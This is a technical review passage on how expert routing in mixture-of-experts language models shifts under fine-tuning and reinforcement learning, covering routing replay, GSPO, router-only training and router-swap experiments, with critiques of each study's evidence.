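*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes ExpertCondenser, a method that seems to do the opposite of rerouting. It runs two routed experts in each layer on every token, while the router still sets their gate weights. The router chooses the remaining experts in the usual way, with a trainable bias added to each expert's score. The method uses no load-balancing loss. The two always-active experts are meant to take in knowledge that would otherwise stay scattered across rarely used ones.

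The team measured how far each tuned model's router probabilities had moved from the base model's, and how much the combined output of each MoE layer had changed. Ordinary SFT shifted the probabilities considerably, while ExpertCondenser barely shifted them but changed the layers' output more. ExpertCondenser also averaged 70.2% on four reasoning benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 66.3% for SFT. He and colleagues conclude that their method adapts the experts and leaves the routing largely intact.

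This conclusion only holds for the router's probabilities. Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models tested, selects four of its 60 routed experts per token, so ExpertCondenser's two permanent experts take up half of every token's selection. If each had previously served 30% of tokens, the top-k overlap with the base model could be at most 65%, even if nothing else changed. The probabilities could stay the same, because the method adds the permanent experts after the router calculates its scores.

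The larger change in output is also ambiguous because it combines changes in routing, expert weights and inputs. Sending a token to two different experts changes the layer's output even without any training. To isolate the effect of the weight changes, the team could give the experts from before and after fine-tuning the same inputs and gate weights.

The load-balancing loss, which ExpertCondenser removes, may also contribute to the large routing shift under ordinary SFT. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing such losses alone raised the average math score from 65.3% to 70.4%. Adding ExpertCondenser's permanent experts and trainable biases raised it to 73.1%.

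Another test by He and colleagues helps interpret the hard-routing experiments in Moonlight. They trained models with the two permanent experts, then evaluated them with those experts competing for selection like any other. Math accuracy fell in both models tested. The team takes this as evidence that the permanent experts had gathered knowledge relevant to the task. The result also shows that accuracy falls when experts are forced to run during training but not afterwards. This mismatch complicates the claim about groups of experts.

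An earlier comparison examined individual neurons inside the experts. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen1.5-MoE and its chat version 1,200 instructions of six types, such as code, math and summarisation. They identified the neurons that were active most often for each instruction. These neurons were spread across the layers in much the same way in both versions, but the chat version had more of them. The team interprets this as the model gaining specialised neurons without changing how it processes instructions.

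That fits reuse only loosely. The number of neurons in each layer can be similar even if the neurons are different or belong to different experts. In an MoE model, a neuron also counts as active only when the router selects its expert. If fine-tuning sent more of an instruction's tokens to one expert, that expert's neurons would be active more often even if their weights hadn't changed. To separate changes in routing from changes in weights, researchers could count how often each neuron is active on only the tokens that reach its expert.

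### Moving tokens towards a task's existing experts

Rerouting can still mean reuse if tokens move to experts that already served the task. Deng and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned models to answer questions in other languages. They first identified the task experts from correct answers in English, then tracked how often tokens selected these experts during fine-tuning on a target language. Tokens selected them more often under ordinary SFT in both of the model–language pairs they tracked. This is rerouting for the target language, but it looks more like reuse for the task because the model makes more use of experts that already helped it answer the same kind of question in English.

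Their own method encourages this shift. They find questions that the model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in the target language. During SFT, an added loss moves the routing for the target-language version towards the English routing, in the middle layers only. The loss covers the probability of each task expert and the total probability of all the other experts, so it doesn't constrain how that total is divided among them.

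Deng and colleagues tested this method on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with three tasks and six languages. It beat ordinary SFT in 53 of 54 combinations and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. On GSM8K, the relative gain tended to be larger where the model answered more questions correctly in English but not in the target language (correlation 0.70), as one would expect if the model is gaining access to an ability it already has. Bengali in OLMoE was an exception. The model answered many questions correctly in English but not in Bengali, yet its Bengali accuracy stayed at 2.2%, perhaps because it knew too little Bengali to benefit.

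The choice of experts accounts for only part of the gain. With Qwen1.5-MoE on Bengali GSM8K, SFT scored 29.5% and the full method 32.9%. Aligning all the experts in the middle layers, rather than just the task experts, gave 31.5%, while aligning the task experts in every layer gave 30.2%. In the base models, routing differs more between languages in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, so forcing the routing there to match English may interfere with processing the language.

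The base model's routes are not always the best ones to keep. With the soft pull in Moonlight, Lee and colleagues improved on SFT by keeping the router near its old choices, but Deng and colleagues improved on it by moving target-language tokens away from their old routes. A measure such as top-k overlap would count the move towards the English task experts as a loss, even though accuracy rose.

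## Routing during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) can also change which experts process a token, and here the change can disrupt training. In the usual RL methods, each update depends on how the probability of an answer has changed since the model generated it, and an MoE model may calculate the old and new probabilities with different experts. Researchers have therefore closely studied how routing changes from one update to the next, but there is much less evidence on how it changes between the start and end of training.

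### How a change of experts disturbs an update

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method for reasoning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

Writing answers is slow, so developers generate a large batch and split it into parts for several updates in a row. After the first update, the model in training is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the importance ratio

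$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer, $x$ is the question, and $y_t$ is the token that follows the tokens $y_{<t}$. GRPO also clips the ratio, which means it ignores a token in a good answer once its ratio rises above a limit such as 1.27, and a token in a bad answer once its ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8.

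Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it. With the same experts, a small update might raise this to 0.11, a ratio of 1.1. If the update also changes which experts are selected and the probability jumps to 0.30, the ratio is 3. Clipping then discards the token if the answer was good, but the ratio has no upper limit for bad answers, so there the token gets three times its normal weight.

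*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such jumps can prevent GRPO from converging on MoE models. It proposes GSPO, which uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, one token with a ratio of 3 raises this mean only from 1 to about 1.0001. Tokens can still change experts under GSPO, but the update is less sensitive to these changes. Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed GSPO, used it to train the latest Qwen3 models of the time.

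### Ten percent per update

Zheng and colleagues found that roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same sample changed after each RL update in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each token uses eight experts in each of the model's 48 layers, or 384 in total, so about 38 of them changed.

It is tempting to multiply this figure up. If 90% of the experts stay the same after one update, 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%, would stay the same after 20. But this is only true if changes never reverse. An expert whose score is close to the top-eight cut-off may drop out after one update and return after the next. The same 10% per update is compatible with very different results:

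| What each update does | Overlap with the original experts after 20 updates |
|---|---|
| Permanently replaces a random 10% of the original experts still in use | 12% |
| Gives every selection a 10% chance of switching between the same two experts | 51% |
| Gives one selection in five an even chance of going to either of two experts, and leaves the rest alone | 90% |

The first assumption also fits poorly with supervised fine-tuning, where Moonlight still had an overlap of 47% after 782 steps. If each step had caused a permanent loss of 10%, the overlap would have fallen to that level after about seven steps. This is only a rough check, because Moonlight is a different model with different training.

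The rate of routing change may also vary during training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tracked the share of tokens routed the same way as in the previous model during RL on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share rose steadily, possibly in part because their method gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted.

Some of the 10% may not come from the update, because small numerical differences can change which experts are selected even when the weights are identical. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the selected experts differ between two runs of the same model without an update in between. One could measure the effect of training on routing directly by running the same text through the model before training and after 20 updates, with a repeated run of the original model as a baseline.

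### Routing replay

Before GSPO, the Qwen team stabilised GRPO with routing replay, which makes the current model use the old model's experts when it calculates the importance ratio. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers.
2. The training software runs these answers through the same model, calculates each token's old probability, and records which experts the router selects in every layer.
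3. For each update, the current model calculates the new probabilities with the recorded experts. In the usual version, its router still sets their gate weights but can't select any others.
4. After the last update, the software discards the recorded routes. The updated model then writes the next batch with its own choice of experts.

Replay therefore fixes routes only within a batch. Tokens can still move to different experts over many batches, because the router keeps learning from the gate weights and its inputs keep changing.

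GRPO training of Qwen3-30B-A3B converged normally with replay but not without it. Replay requires extra memory and communication. An answer of 32,768 tokens involves about 12.6 million expert choices in this model, so storing the routes for 1,024 such answers takes around 13 gigabytes, even at one byte per choice. The team also warned that replay can limit the model's usable capacity.

### Replaying the inference engine's routes

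Developers usually write answers with one program, the inference engine, and update the model with another, the training engine. The two round numbers differently, which can change the selected experts before any update has taken place. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate this effect from that of the updates. Leaving out the question and the earlier tokens, the ratio is

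$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e_{\text{now}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{inf}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{train}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{inf}})}}_{\text{difference between engines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e_{\text{now}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{train}})}}_{\text{change since the answer}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old model in the inference engine, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same model in the training engine. They select experts $e_{\text{inf}}$ and $e_{\text{train}}$ respectively, and the current model selects $e_{\text{now}}$. The original form of replay, called R2, replaces $e_{\text{now}}$ with $e_{\text{train}}$, so the numerator and denominator of the last fraction use the same experts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed R3 in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training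 and Inference Routers*. R3 uses $e_{\text{inf}}$ throughout, which removes the routing differences from both fractions.

Either version also changes what the training optimises, since the final model will choose its own experts. R3 causes this distortion in every update, while R2 avoids it in the first update of each batch, when the recorded routes are still the model's own.

The Qwen team tested this trade-off on a 30-billion-parameter model with 4,096 math problems. They ran the inference engine at lower precision than the training engine to widen the gap between the two. With one update per batch, R3 narrowed this gap but didn't raise scores, and the best method used no replay. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but R3 did better with four or eight, where training was unstable with R2. Leaving out either replay or clipping made training collapse early with two or four updates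 per batch.

The result for one update per batch contradicts what Ma and colleagues reported. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and were an easier test because they ran inference at higher precision.

Once training was stable, runs with and without replay reached similar peak scores. This weakens the team's earlier concern about capacity, at least for math. Replay seems to affect whether training stays stable more than how good the model can become.

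### Experts that replay leaves out

Replay also affects which experts can learn from a token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, worked out the gradients for a single layer. If the layer uses a set of experts $S$ with renormalised gate weights $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to expert $j$'s router score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\Bigl(a_j - \sum_{e \in S} g_e a_e\Bigr) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

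The number $a_j$ measures how strongly expert $j$'s output pushes the loss up. Training raises the expert's score if its output is better than the set's weighted average and lowers the score if the output is worse. An expert outside the set gets no direct gradient for its score or weights.

In the earlier four-expert example, the old model selects experts 1 and 2, and the tuned model selects experts 1 and 3. Under replay, the layer uses experts 1 and 2. Expert 3 gets no gradient from this token, and the router can't learn whether switching to expert 3 would help. Expert 2 gets a gradient even though the current router no longer selects it. Expert 3 can still learn from other tokens whose recorded routes include it, or from the next batch.

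Replay could therefore favour reuse, because a newly selected expert receives no credit until the next batch. A model trained with replay might keep more of its old routes than one trained with GSPO, even if both learn the task equally well. Comparing their routes at the end of training would test this.

Jin and colleagues propose leaving the routes unconstrained and discarding the answers whose routes differ most between the inference engine and the current model. For each answer, they calculate the total variation distance between expert use in the two, averaged over the layers. Among answers of similar length, they drop the 8% with the largest distances. They combine this filter with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps large token ratios. The table gives the best score each method reached on the AIME 2025 competition with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In asynchronous training, the model generates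 answers while updates continue, so some answers come from older versions.

| Method | 1 update per batch | 4 updates | 16 updates | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2% | 50.8% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| GRPO with R3 | 65.4% | 57.9% | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with TIS | 71.3% | 60.3% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with TIS and the drift filter | 72.4% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 59.6% |

R3 made almost no difference with one update per batch but helped with four or 16, consistent with the Qwen team's December results. TIS did better than R3 in every column, even though it doesn't account for routing. The comparison doesn't include R3 together with TIS, so it can't establish that the filter is better than replay.

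It is also unclear whether the filter works because it measures routing. Jin and colleagues didn't try discarding 8% of answers at random, or the 8% whose token probabilities differed most. The distance also misses routing changes that cancel out across tokens.

*PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, adding a small matrix to each router and training it to predict the router's probabilities a few updates later. The model uses these predictions to select experts while writing answers, then replays the same experts during the updates, so gradients can reach experts that the router is likely to select soon. On AIME 2024, a Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base model trained this way scored 40.3%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary replay and 30.9% for GSPO. If better prediction explains the gain, at least some router changes must follow a consistent direction rather than switch back and forth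 at the cut-off.

### Freezing the router

Zhang and colleagues compared freezing the router throughout training with two kinds of replay, and none of the three made training satisfactorily stable. They used a small model with 385 million parameters, trained on Countdown, an arithmetic game. One kind of replay copied the old router's scores, which also prevents the router from learning. The other reused only the old choice of experts and let the current router calculate its own scores.

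This appears to contradict the Qwen team's finding that replay is essential, but the models are very different. The small model has eight experts per layer and selects only one for each token, so changing that expert replaces the layer's entire expert output. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts per token, so changing one replaces only one of eight contributions. Freezing the router doesn't keep the routes constant, so the failure of freezing doesn't show that the model needed to learn new routes.

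Zhang and colleagues' own method reduces a token's weight according to how much the router's probabilities for that token's old experts have changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1% across five math benchmarks after training with this method, compared with 76.4% with GSPO and 71.5% with GRPO. The model had scored 74.2% before training, so GRPO made it worse. The 0.7-point lead over GSPO is small, but the result suggests that RL can succeed without fixing the routes or ignoring changes to them.

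### Expert use after training

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared expert use in Qwen3-30B-A3B after different kinds of training. Its method, MoEvolve, makes a copy of the model that activates all 128 experts, trains the copy with distillation and RL, and then distils it back into the original model, which activates only eight. Expert use was more even after MoEvolve than after the strong baselines, and closest to the original model's routing pattern.

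The ranking implies that the strong baselines concentrated tokens on fewer experts than MoEvolve did. It doesn't by itself show that RL concentrates routing more than supervised training does. MoEvolve also includes an RL stage, so RL doesn't always concentrate routing.

MoEvolve produced the highest-scoring model, which also had the smallest change in expert use. It raised the average math score from 37.6% to 59.8%, while RL applied directly to the original model raised it to 53.3%. As with supervised fine-tuning, the size of the routing change is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. Totals for expert use stay the same when two tokens swap experts, so MoEvolve may have changed more routes than the totals show.

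Comparisons of this kind need to use the same text for every model. RL changes what a model writes, often making its answers longer or more repetitive. If researchers measure each model on its own answers, expert use can shift even if RL hasn't changed how the model routes any given text.

### Does RL change routes rather than knowledge?

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, argue that RL teaches a model new routes and largely leaves the knowledge in its experts alone. They used two stages of RL to train Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct to reason about speech, music and other sounds. Its accuracy on the MMAR audio benchmark rose from 70.1% to 74.0%. They then measured the "drift" of each component's weights:

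$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

The norm $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The approximate values were:

| Component | Stage 1, lowest layer | Stage 1, near the top | Stage 2, lowest layer | Stage 2, near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| Experts | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

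Near the top of the network, the router drifted about three times as much as the experts, but in the lowest layer the experts drifted about four times as much as the router. The claim therefore applies at most to the upper layers.

Dividing by the original norm allows comparisons between matrices of different sizes, but it makes drift depend on how large the original weights were. If a typical router weight is 0.01, a typical expert weight is 0.03, and training moves both by 0.00002, the router drifts 0.2% and the experts 0.067%, a ratio of three. This could well happen in practice, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, tends to move weights by similar amounts regardless of their size. He and colleagues don't give the norms needed to rule it out.

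The figure for the experts also combines all 128 in a layer. In the upper layers, many had hardly changed, while a few had drifted moderately. The combined figure can therefore be low even if the experts that matter for the task changed much more. The team's plot of individual experts uses a scale that runs up to 0.14% for the first stage, not far below the router's 0.18%. The most changed experts may not be in the upper layers, however.

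Rounding could distort both figures. The team trained in BF16, a number format whose neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If they compared weights saved in this format, rounding would have erased many smaller changes, and the measured drift would come from the minority of weights that moved far enough to round to a different value.

Routing depends on the router's inputs as well as its weights, so even an accurate measure of router drift doesn't measure rerouting. He and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same input and compared their internal vectors. After the first stage, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) rose from about 0.040 in layer 40 to 0.061 in layer 47. For vectors of equal length, that is a change of 28% to 35% of their length, compared with less than 0.2% for the router's weights. Much of the change in the inputs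 may have no effect on routing, but these figures make it quite possible that any rerouting came mainly from changes in the rest of the network.

The team could test the claim directly by recording which experts each model selects for the same text. They could also put only the trained routers into the original model, then only the trained experts, to see which swap improves accuracy.

He and colleagues suggest that future RL could save compute by training only the routers. But this approach led to collapse in one experiment by Chen and colleagues, who were using distillation to repair a Qwen3 model that had got worse when they activated all 128 experts. Training only the experts gave an average math score of 33.3%, compared with 37.6% for training everything. However, because every expert was already active, the routers could change only the gate weights, not which experts received each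 token.

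## Whether a change of route changes behaviour

To establish whether new routes affect a model's answers, researchers have to change the routes and measure the output, because counting how many tokens go to each expert doesn't show this. Route shifts caused only by a change of prompt have a modest effect, much of which random noise can reproduce. But training only the routers can raise benchmark scores by several points. The results probably differ because training selects routes for their effect on the answer, while a change of prompt does not. Ordinary fine-tuning probably causes both kinds of route change, and no one seems to have measured how much each contributes.

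### The same weights with and without an example

Caruzzo and colleagues ran seven MoE models twice on 200 medical questions from PubMedQA and 200 math problems from GSM8K, once with a worked example in the prompt and once without. The setup comes from self-distillation, a training method in which a model with an example in its prompt teaches the same model without one. Both runs use identical weights, but the example changes the vectors that reach each router, so some tokens go to different experts.

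At each MoE layer, the team divided the difference between the two runs into a routing term $A$, which corresponds to the change of route in the earlier identity, and a content term, which corresponds to the change of input. The content term would also occur in a dense model.

They then compared the size of $A$ with the layer's whole output, $y$, and with the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The two ratios are related:

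$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert \text{residual}\rVert} = \frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} \times \frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\lVert \text{residual}\rVert}$$

Across the seven models and both sets of questions, the routing term was 8.5% to 13.9% as large as the layer's output, but only 1.9% to 6.1% as large as the residual stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the highest figures relative to the layer's output (13.3% on the medical questions) and the lowest relative to the residual stream (1.9%), because its MoE layers add relatively little to the stream. OLMoE's layers add much more, and its figures were 12.4% and 5.6%. A change of route may therefore alter a layer's output more in one model than in another, yet pass on a smaller disturbance to later layers.

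The content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing term in every model. The first range doesn't hold for all models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the routing term was 19% to 20% of the layer's output, though still only 3% of the residual stream. In Beyonder-4x7B, which its developer assembled from four dense models with a common ancestor, the routing term was just over 1% of the layer's output. Its gate weights moved about as much as those in other models, but its experts were probably so similar that it hardly mattered which of them processed a token.

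Shared experts also limit the routing term. Gradually switching them off raised the routing term from 2.4% to 4.0% of the residual stream in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 4.0% to 7.7% in Gravity-16B-A3B. Most of the increase came from the routing term growing, not from the residual stream shrinking. The shared experts seem to keep the two runs' vectors similar, which keeps their routes similar.

### Adding only the routing term

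The size of a disturbance doesn't determine its effect on the answer, so Caruzzo and colleagues also tested the effect directly in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model without the example and added the recorded routing term at every MoE layer. This changed the model's most likely next token at 3.1% to 4.0% of positions on the medical questions, which is 40% to 45% as many changes as the example caused when it was in the prompt. Random noise of the same size caused 58% to 74% as many changes as the routing term.

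Most of the routing term's effect therefore came from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. Direction mattered far more for the content term, which had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of equally large noise, compared with 1.54 to 2.05 times for the routing term. These ratios must use a different measure of effect, since the figures for changed tokens imply only 1.35 to 1.72 for the routing term. A repeat on GSM8K gave similar results.

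The routing effect is still not trivial, since 3% to 4% of a 500-token answer would be 15 to 20 positions where the model now prefers a different token. Some of these changes could be harmless, such as swapping synonyms, but a single changed digit could make a math answer wrong. The team measured only next-token predictions, so the effect on whole answers is unknown.

The experiment also changed no weights, so it doesn't measure fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the experts themselves may compute something different, and routing changes may have built up over hundreds of updates. Caruzzo and colleagues explicitly exclude these accumulated changes from their conclusions. Their results show that a count of changed routes is not enough to infer a change in behaviour, but the routing changes from fine-tuning may still matter.

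### Routes copied from another solution

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested larger routing changes, again without changing any weights. They asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a math solution was correct. Each of the 290 pairs of solutions had one with a correct step and one with an error at that step. While a model judged one solution, they replaced its router scores with those recorded on another, so the text stayed the same but its tokens went to experts chosen for different text.

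The router scores contain information about errors. In eight models, a simple classifier trained on these scores, given one correct and one incorrect step, would identify the correct one 80% to 88% of the time. One might therefore expect that using the routes from an incorrect step would make the model more likely to judge a step incorrect.

Routes copied from another step usually didn't make the model's judgment follow that step's correctness. Replacing the router scores in every MoE layer changed 6% to 23% of the verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. But when Du and colleagues compared routes from correct and incorrect steps on the same solution, the difference was clear in only one of the nine models, GPT-OSS-20B. With nine models and no correction for multiple tests, there is about a one-in-five chance of at least one such result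 even if routes never have this effect. When they instead replaced the whole residual vector after a single layer, the judgment followed the correctness of the source step in eight of the nine models.

In all nine models, routes from a different problem also changed more verdicts than routes from the paired solution did. This fits Caruzzo and colleagues' finding that part of the effect of a routing change comes from disturbing the computation, not from what the new routes encode. The disturbance was larger here because the team replaced the scores for the entire step in every layer.

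### Better routes that the router doesn't select

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, searched for routes that would improve a model's predictions. They had four MoE models solve problems and kept the solutions with correct final answers. At each token in these solutions, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts in one layer. They drew each set at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the actual next token when using each set.

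The table gives results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on hard math problems. The team grouped tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes: above 90%, between 50% and 90%, or at most 50%.

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Probability with the usual route | Probability with the best of 33 routes | How often the usual route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
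| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

The choice of experts hardly matters for most tokens, but for the fragile ones, the best alternative set of experts raised the probability of the next token by about 20 percentage points. The gaps were similar in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE but smaller in GPT-OSS-20B, at about 12 points. The team attributes them to training, which gives the router no direct signal about experts it didn't select.

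The 20-point gap overstates how badly the router chooses, because the team picked the best route after seeing the next token. If the routes' effects were random and roughly normally distributed, the best of 32 would be about two standard deviations above the average, even if no route were generally better than the others. The low figures in the last column are also less striking than they look, because the usual route has no noise added and so may tend to fall near the middle, seldom being the best or the worst. On fragile tokens, it was among the top ten of 33 routes 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance.

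A useful control would be to search for the routes that most increase the probability of a plausible but wrong next token. If that probability rose as much as the correct token's did, the gap would mainly show that fragile predictions are easy to shift in any direction.

### Training only the last router

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router can learn to choose better routes without access to the next token. They trained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's weights, on about 2,200 correct solutions to hard math problems. For each difficult token, they sampled alternative routes and looked for one with a lower loss than the current route. Training then raised the router's scores for experts that appeared only in the better route, lowered them for experts that appeared only in the current one, and left experts in both unaffected.

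They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT math competitions, with 160 answers per problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ answers is correct. The new router did slightly better for most values of $K$, and for some the difference was larger than the uncertainty from sampling answers. That uncertainty doesn't include the choice of problems or chance differences between training runs. They call the result a "minimal existence check", not a method for improving models.

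It is also unclear how the new router helps. On the same correct solutions, the average probability of the next token barely rose, from about 89.6% with the old router to 89.8% with the new one when the team's figures for the three types of token are combined. That difference is not far above rounding error. The new router may help mainly by making the model's solutions more varied, which can raise pass@K. Comparing it with a router trained towards randomly chosen routes would help to separate the effect of better routing from that of greater variety.

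### Training several routers

The gains were much larger in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025). Its method, RoMA, trains the routers in the last five layers and freezes everything else. It trains on the correct answers and also pulls each question's gate weights towards those of three similar questions that the model already answers correctly. An embedding model, which converts text into vectors that can be compared, identifies the similar questions. The training set has 49,000 examples, mostly of general knowledge, common sense and science.

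The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks. "Ordinary router training" uses only the correct answers, without the pull towards similar questions. For the last column, the team used each test question's correct answer to choose the best gate weights for that question, so no real router could be expected to reach this score.

| Model | No training | Ordinary router training | RoMA | Best routes with the answer known |
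|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 66.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.5% | 83.8% |

In OLMoE, the result depended on which routes the method pulled towards. When it used three randomly chosen questions instead of similar ones, the score was 67.8%, almost the same as with no training and below ordinary router training. Pulling strongly on the routes is therefore not enough to improve the score, and pulling in an arbitrary direction can apparently cancel the benefit of training on the correct answers.

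Some of the gain may come from learning how to choose among given answers rather than from better use of the experts' knowledge. Seven of the eight benchmarks require this, as do many of the training examples. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt raised the averages to 71.2%, 69.8% and 76.0%, nearly the same as ordinary router training. RoMA also improved scores on GSM8K, which requires worked answers and is unlike anything in the training set, but by less than its average gain (2.9 to 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.6).

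The comparison also doesn't include training the experts on the same 49,000 examples, so it is unknown how much of the gain from full fine-tuning training only the routers could achieve. In the adapter experiments described earlier, training the router as well as an adapter didn't raise the task score, so router training may matter more when the rest of the model is frozen.

A third study, *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects from applying LoRA to the routers in the last three layers of Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all nine was 0.6 points. On GSM8K, the models answered about 3 to 22 more of the 1,319 questions correctly. In the ninth combination, Mixtral's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue fell from 51.4% to 50.1%.

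Hu and colleagues also changed the routing by hand. They identified "driver experts", whose router scores had the greatest influence on the output, and multiplied those scores by a factor such as 1.2. This raised emotion-recognition accuracy by 3.0 to 5.5 points. In their results, training the router worked better for Qwen1.5-MoE on math, and for both DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on MMLU, which contradicts their conclusion that raising the scores of important experts always works better.

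The math results also need checking. In each of the three models, raising the scores of driver experts gave the same accuracy, to four decimal places, as raising the scores of "domain experts", which the team had identified by how often and how confidently the router selected them. The two groups may contain the same experts on this task, or one row of results may be a copying error.

Mixtral may have less to gain from router training because it has only eight experts per layer. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cites work by Hyeon and Do in which retraining routers after compression restored substantial accuracy in models with many small experts but very little in Mixtral. Choosing two of eight experts allows 28 combinations, while choosing eight of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion. But Mixtral also had the largest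 math gain in the study by Hu and colleagues, so the number of experts can't be the whole explanation.

Training only the routers can also make a model behave in unwanted ways on particular inputs, according to *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (ICML 2026).

### Selected routes and drifting routes

These results are compatible because two routing changes of the same size can have very different effects. For a small change, the effect on the loss is approximately

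$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \cdot A$$

where $\nabla_y \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $A$ is again the change in output due to routing. The loss falls most when $A$ points directly against the gradient, and hardly changes when the two are at right angles. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Router training favours changes that point against the gradient. When a prompt changes, nothing selects the new routes for their effect on the answer.

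The routing changes caused by a new prompt aren't completely random, because the router learned during pretraining to respond to context. This could explain why the routing term in Caruzzo and colleagues' experiment had slightly more effect than noise.

The size of a route change also matters, and a large one can be disastrous even if it is arbitrary rather than optimised. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports three tests of perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, in a model that uses eight experts per token. Keeping the router's selected experts but discarding its weights for them raised perplexity by about 50%. Sampling eight experts according to the router's probabilities raised it by 310%, and picking eight at random raised it by 1,667%. A modest drift towards experts that the router already rates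 highly may do little, but sending tokens to unrelated experts severely damages the model's ability to predict text.

Ordinary fine-tuning lies between drift and selection. Gradients push the router towards useful experts, but the load-balancing loss and changes elsewhere in the model can also move tokens between experts. In Moonlight, tokens still changed experts when a penalty held the router's weights nearly fixed. Even this may not be pure drift, because the layers below the router can learn to produce vectors that send tokens to more useful experts.

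### Exchanging routers between two tuned models

Researchers can test how much a tuned router contributes by moving it into another version of the model. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with two versions of OLMoE fine-tuned from the same base model on the same instruction data. One version was trained with eight experts per token and the other with a random number between six and ten, so that experts just below the usual cutoff could also learn. Both used eight in the tests.

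The version with a varying number of experts did slightly better. The team then swapped the two routers and left all other weights unchanged. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks.

| | Other weights from fixed training | Other weights from varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Router from fixed training | 30.57 | 31.29 |
| Router from varied training | 30.86 | 31.41 |

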